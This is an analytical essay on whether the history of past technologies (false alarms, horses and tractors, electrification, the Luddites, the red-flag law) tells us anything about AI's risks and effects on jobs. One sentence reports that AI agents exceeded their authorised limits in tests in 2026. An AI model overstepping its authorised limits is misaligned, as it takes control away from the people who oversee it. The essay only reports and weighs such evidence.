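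Suppose that 100 of 2,000 new technologies are dangerous, and people raise the alarm about 95 of those. If they also raise it about 80 percent of the 1,900 harmless ones, there are 1,520 false alarms, and only 95 of the 1,615 alarms, or about 6 percent, are correct. If they raise it about 20 percent of the harmless ones, there are 380 false alarms, and 95 of the 475 alarms, or 20 percent, are correct.

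So in a society that panics about nearly everything, an alarm raises the probability of danger only slightly, from 5 percent to about 6 percent. It is therefore a mistake to become more confident that AI is safe because people have always panicked about new machines. An alarm would be evidence of safety only if people raised alarms more often about harmless technologies than about dangerous ones.

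Nobody knows the false-alarm rate, since historians have paid far more attention to technologies that caused alarm than to those that didn't. The rate must also depend on who gives the warning and why. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticises the reaction to warnings from two Anthropic researchers in 2026. Jacob Coxon resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone, and Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10 percent. The article points out that such claims go back at least to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and complains that journalists rarely asked where they came from.

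If the two researchers had only repeated what they read in the book, their warnings would add little evidence to it. But the book's claims are no less likely to be true because they are twelve years old. A warning based on a new observation should count for more, because people would be less likely to make that observation if AI were harmless. One such observation is that AI agents exceeded their authorised limits in 2026, although a system can misbehave in a test without being able to destroy a civilisation.

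### Workers and horses

The economist Wassily Leontief made the best-known objection to taking comfort from the history of employment. He wrote in 1983 that people would become less important in production, as horses did when farmers bought tractors.

Horses are an example of how a reassuring record can end. Their numbers in the United States kept growing during the railway age, because people needed them to haul goods to and from stations, and by 1900 there were more than 21 million horses and mules. Anyone looking back over the previous sixty years could have concluded that engines always create more work for horses. Then cars, lorries and tractors took over the hauling and ploughing, and by 1960 only about 3 million were left.

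Unlike horses, people can retrain, start businesses, own machines and vote. Owning machines and voting could give people a share of what the machines produce, so they need not suffer the horses' fate. But neither would guarantee them jobs. Retraining helps only if there is other work that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

AI might be able to do both the old jobs and the new ones. Suppose an AI system can do any office task as well as a person for $2 an hour, and companies can run as many copies as they want. Even if a new product then created thousands of office jobs, no employer would have a reason to pay a person more than $2 an hour to do them. Economists usually answer fears of automation by arguing that cheaper goods leave customers with money to spend on other things, but that spending wouldn't help office workers here, because AI could also do the office work it creates.

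Workers would be better off if computing power were scarce, because companies would then use AI where it earned the most and hire people for the rest. Customers may also prefer a human nurse or teacher, and the law may require a person to take responsibility for some decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more of people's work to consist of controlling AI. That is possible, but it assumes that people will remain better than AI at controlling AI.

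The online essay *is ai as normal technology a misnomer* suggests that "normal" is the wrong word for AI if AI will be able to replace people in much of what they do within a few decades. This is partly an argument about a word, since Narayanan and Kapoor already agree that AI will transform work. But it shows that "normal" can describe two very different futures, one in which nearly everyone's job changes and one in which many people have no job. The record of the 1960s supports the first future only as long as there is valuable work that machines can't do.

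### Fast laboratories and slow offices

AI has also improved much faster than motors or mainframes did. Narayanan answers that a faster first stage makes little difference if the last one still takes decades. He argues that no laboratory achievement will suddenly put everyone out of work. The slow gains from factory electrification and the modest rise in finished software support his argument.

His answer is less convincing if AI can do the reorganising too. Factory owners needed decades partly because people had to redesign the buildings, and the motors couldn't help with that. An AI system might design the new procedures, train the staff and write the software that connects departments. New companies could also start with AI instead of adapting old offices to it.

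*Lab vs. Life* compares Narayanan and Kapoor's normal technology essay with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a company develops superintelligence largely inside its own laboratory. If progress depends on constant feedback from people who use AI in the world, as Narayanan and Kapoor think, slow adoption also slows research. But slow adoption elsewhere wouldn't slow a laboratory that can get what it needs from its own experiments.

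Slow adoption also offers little protection from some of AI's dangers. A hospital may take ten years to adopt an AI system safely, but a criminal can use AI to break into its computers before then. The forty-year delay in factories is therefore better evidence about productivity and jobs than about accidents or deliberate attacks.

### The extinction that nobody could record

If a technology had caused human extinction, no one would be left to record it. Suppose that 640 planets each develop six technologies, and that each technology has an even chance of wiping out the inhabitants. The inhabitants of only about ten planets would survive all six. Historians on each of those planets would record six technologies and no extinction, just as they would if every technology had been harmless. Humanity's survival alone is therefore poor evidence that the risks were small.

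This problem does not affect lesser disasters. If electricity had caused permanent mass unemployment, or a computer fault had killed a million people, survivors would have recorded it. Nobody has described a way that electric motors could kill everyone, which is a better reason than humanity's survival to think they were never going to. The missing record removes one reason for thinking that AI won't cause extinction, but it gives no reason to think that it will.

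In a July 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. If they are right, a low estimate based on past scares is also too unreliable, whether it draws on six scares or sixty.

### Stories that end well

The economic historian Adam Tooze (2026) objects to the comfort people find in historical analogies in *Against historic normalization*. He thinks people who are uncertain about the present turn to history and find a story whose ending they already know. Those who compare the present to fascism know that fascism lost, and those who compare it to the nuclear arms race know that the superpowers avoided a nuclear war. The happy ending consoles them even if they never mention it, and they overlook what is new.

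His main example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He argues that the AI race is different because private greed and risky finance drive it. The American government could have cancelled that project without crashing the stock market, but he doubts that anyone could stop the AI boom so easily.

People can take comfort from the histories of electric motors and the automation scare in the same way, by choosing where to end them, though Tooze discusses neither. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* reports that the British government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, the textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Industrialisation eventually made people much richer. But wages lagged behind rising profits and productivity for about three decades before the 1840s, a period historians call Engels' Pause, so a weaver who was 25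 in 1812 would have been about 53 when it ended.

However, a comforting analogy can still be correct, and some analogies, such as Leontief's horses, are not comforting. Speculative finance is also older than Tooze's contrast might suggest. Samuel Insull built an empire of American electricity companies on borrowed money, and its collapse in 1932 ruined many small investors. In this respect, electricity is a better comparison than the Manhattan Project, though not a reassuring one. Tooze's criticism is strongest against people who stop looking once they find a comparison they like. A 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, *ai is not normal technology*, suggests that their essay has stayed popular mainly because people want it to be true, and its author admits to wanting this too.

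### The burden of proof, for doom and for abundance

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Fisher and Severini, political scientists at Georgetown University, criticise confident predictions about the distant future. They argue that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is largely about how history works, which computing experts are not especially qualified to judge. They think anyone who expects human-level AI soon has to defend three claims: that intelligence without a biological brain is possible and recognisable, that long-run historical patterns will continue, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Someone who calls the transformation inevitable has to be certain of all three.

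A forecaster who is fairly sure of each claim in a prediction may still be too confident about the whole. If a prediction depends on three independent claims, each with an 80 percent chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

Fisher and Severini's examples show that long extrapolations can predict too much growth or too little. In the 1900s the historian Henry Adams extended the growth of coal output into a general law of acceleration, and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. A century later, the forecaster Theodore Modis, a critic of such exponential curves, fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at about 72 percent, though he called this forecast notional. Fisher and Severini put American use at about 92 percent and still rising.

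Their third requirement seems too strict. Electricity transformed factories and homes without improving exponentially forever, and AI might transform offices even if it stopped improving in 2035. They are more persuasive when they warn that believing powerful AI is inevitable can help bring it about, since it gives each government and company a reason to race to build it first.

The same burden of proof applies to promises of rapid abundance. Kapoor and colleagues report that many heads of AI companies expect a century of progress within a few years, but they doubt this and give medicine as an example. If it takes four years to find a drug and eight to test it on patients, an AI system that finds drugs instantly reduces the total from twelve years to eight. To shorten it further, people would also have to change how they test drugs. An IMF article (2025) likewise suggests that AI may rival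 steam and electricity but that its full economic effect will take time.

Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, recalls a 2017 meeting where someone now famous in Silicon Valley pointed to a green field and said that robots would be building skyscrapers there in eighteen months. That is only one anecdote, but the eight dated forecasts that Turing, Dostert, Newell and Simon made about thinking machines did little better. None came true on time and four came true late, so Laplace's rule gives the next such forecast a 1 in 10 chance of coming true on time and a 1 in 2 chance of coming true eventually. Simon had a part in five of the eight, so these estimates are as fragile as those for catastrophes. Still, a sceptic who uses old failures to dismiss warnings about AI should be just as doubtful of a company that promises to cure most diseases by 2035.

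### Three questions for any analogy

Henry Farrell's *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* compares hopes that AI will bring immortality and limitless wealth with the dreams of Renaissance alchemists. The hopes are similar, but alchemists failed because no chemical process can turn lead into gold. Using their failure as evidence about AI requires a corresponding reason why AI can't do what its promoters hope.

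To make an analogy useful, a writer should therefore state what mechanism the two cases share, which difference between them matters most, and what observation would show that the comparison no longer holds.

The investor Marc Andreessen has compared people who resist AI to the British lawmakers who once required a man with a red flag to walk in front of motor vehicles. In his analogy, frightened lawmakers delay a useful machine. But the economist John Quiggin (2026) points out in *The red flag (not that one)* that Parliament had steam-powered farm engines in mind, and that it dropped the flag requirement in 1878, before Karl Benz had built his first petrol car. When Parliament repealed the rest of the law in 1896, England had at most a few dozen cars.

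Later events count against Andreessen's comparison too. Britain abolished its speed limit for cars in 1931, and in 1934 cars killed more than 7,000 people. In 1935 the government introduced a limit of 30 miles an hour in built-up areas and enforced it, and road deaths fell by more than 10 percent in a year. Compulsory driving tests, which began the same year, may explain part of the fall. These precautions were hardly pointless, and Britain still ended up with millions of cars.

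The table applies the three questions to the main comparisons between AI and earlier technologies.

| Comparison | Shared mechanism | Most important difference | Observation that would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI and factory electrification | Firms gain little until they reorganise their work | AI may be able to do some of the reorganising | Many firms gain a great deal by putting AI into existing jobs and changing nothing else |
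| AI and the automation of the 1960s | Machines replace some workers, and growing demand creates other jobs | The computers of the 1960s could do few of the new jobs | Unemployment keeps rising while total spending grows strongly, because employers give the new work to AI |
| Workers and horses | Nobody pays for labour that a machine can do more cheaply | People can retrain, own the machines and vote | Pay keeps rising in occupations where AI can cheaply do nearly every task |

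Makrehchi proposes further tests, such as whether AI overwhelms labour markets, schools and the law within months or they adapt within years. Like the observations in the table, these tests need dates and numbers before anyone can apply them fairly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that people with opposite views of AI can each find their own self-evident. People who write down beforehand what would change their minds are less likely to explain away the result.
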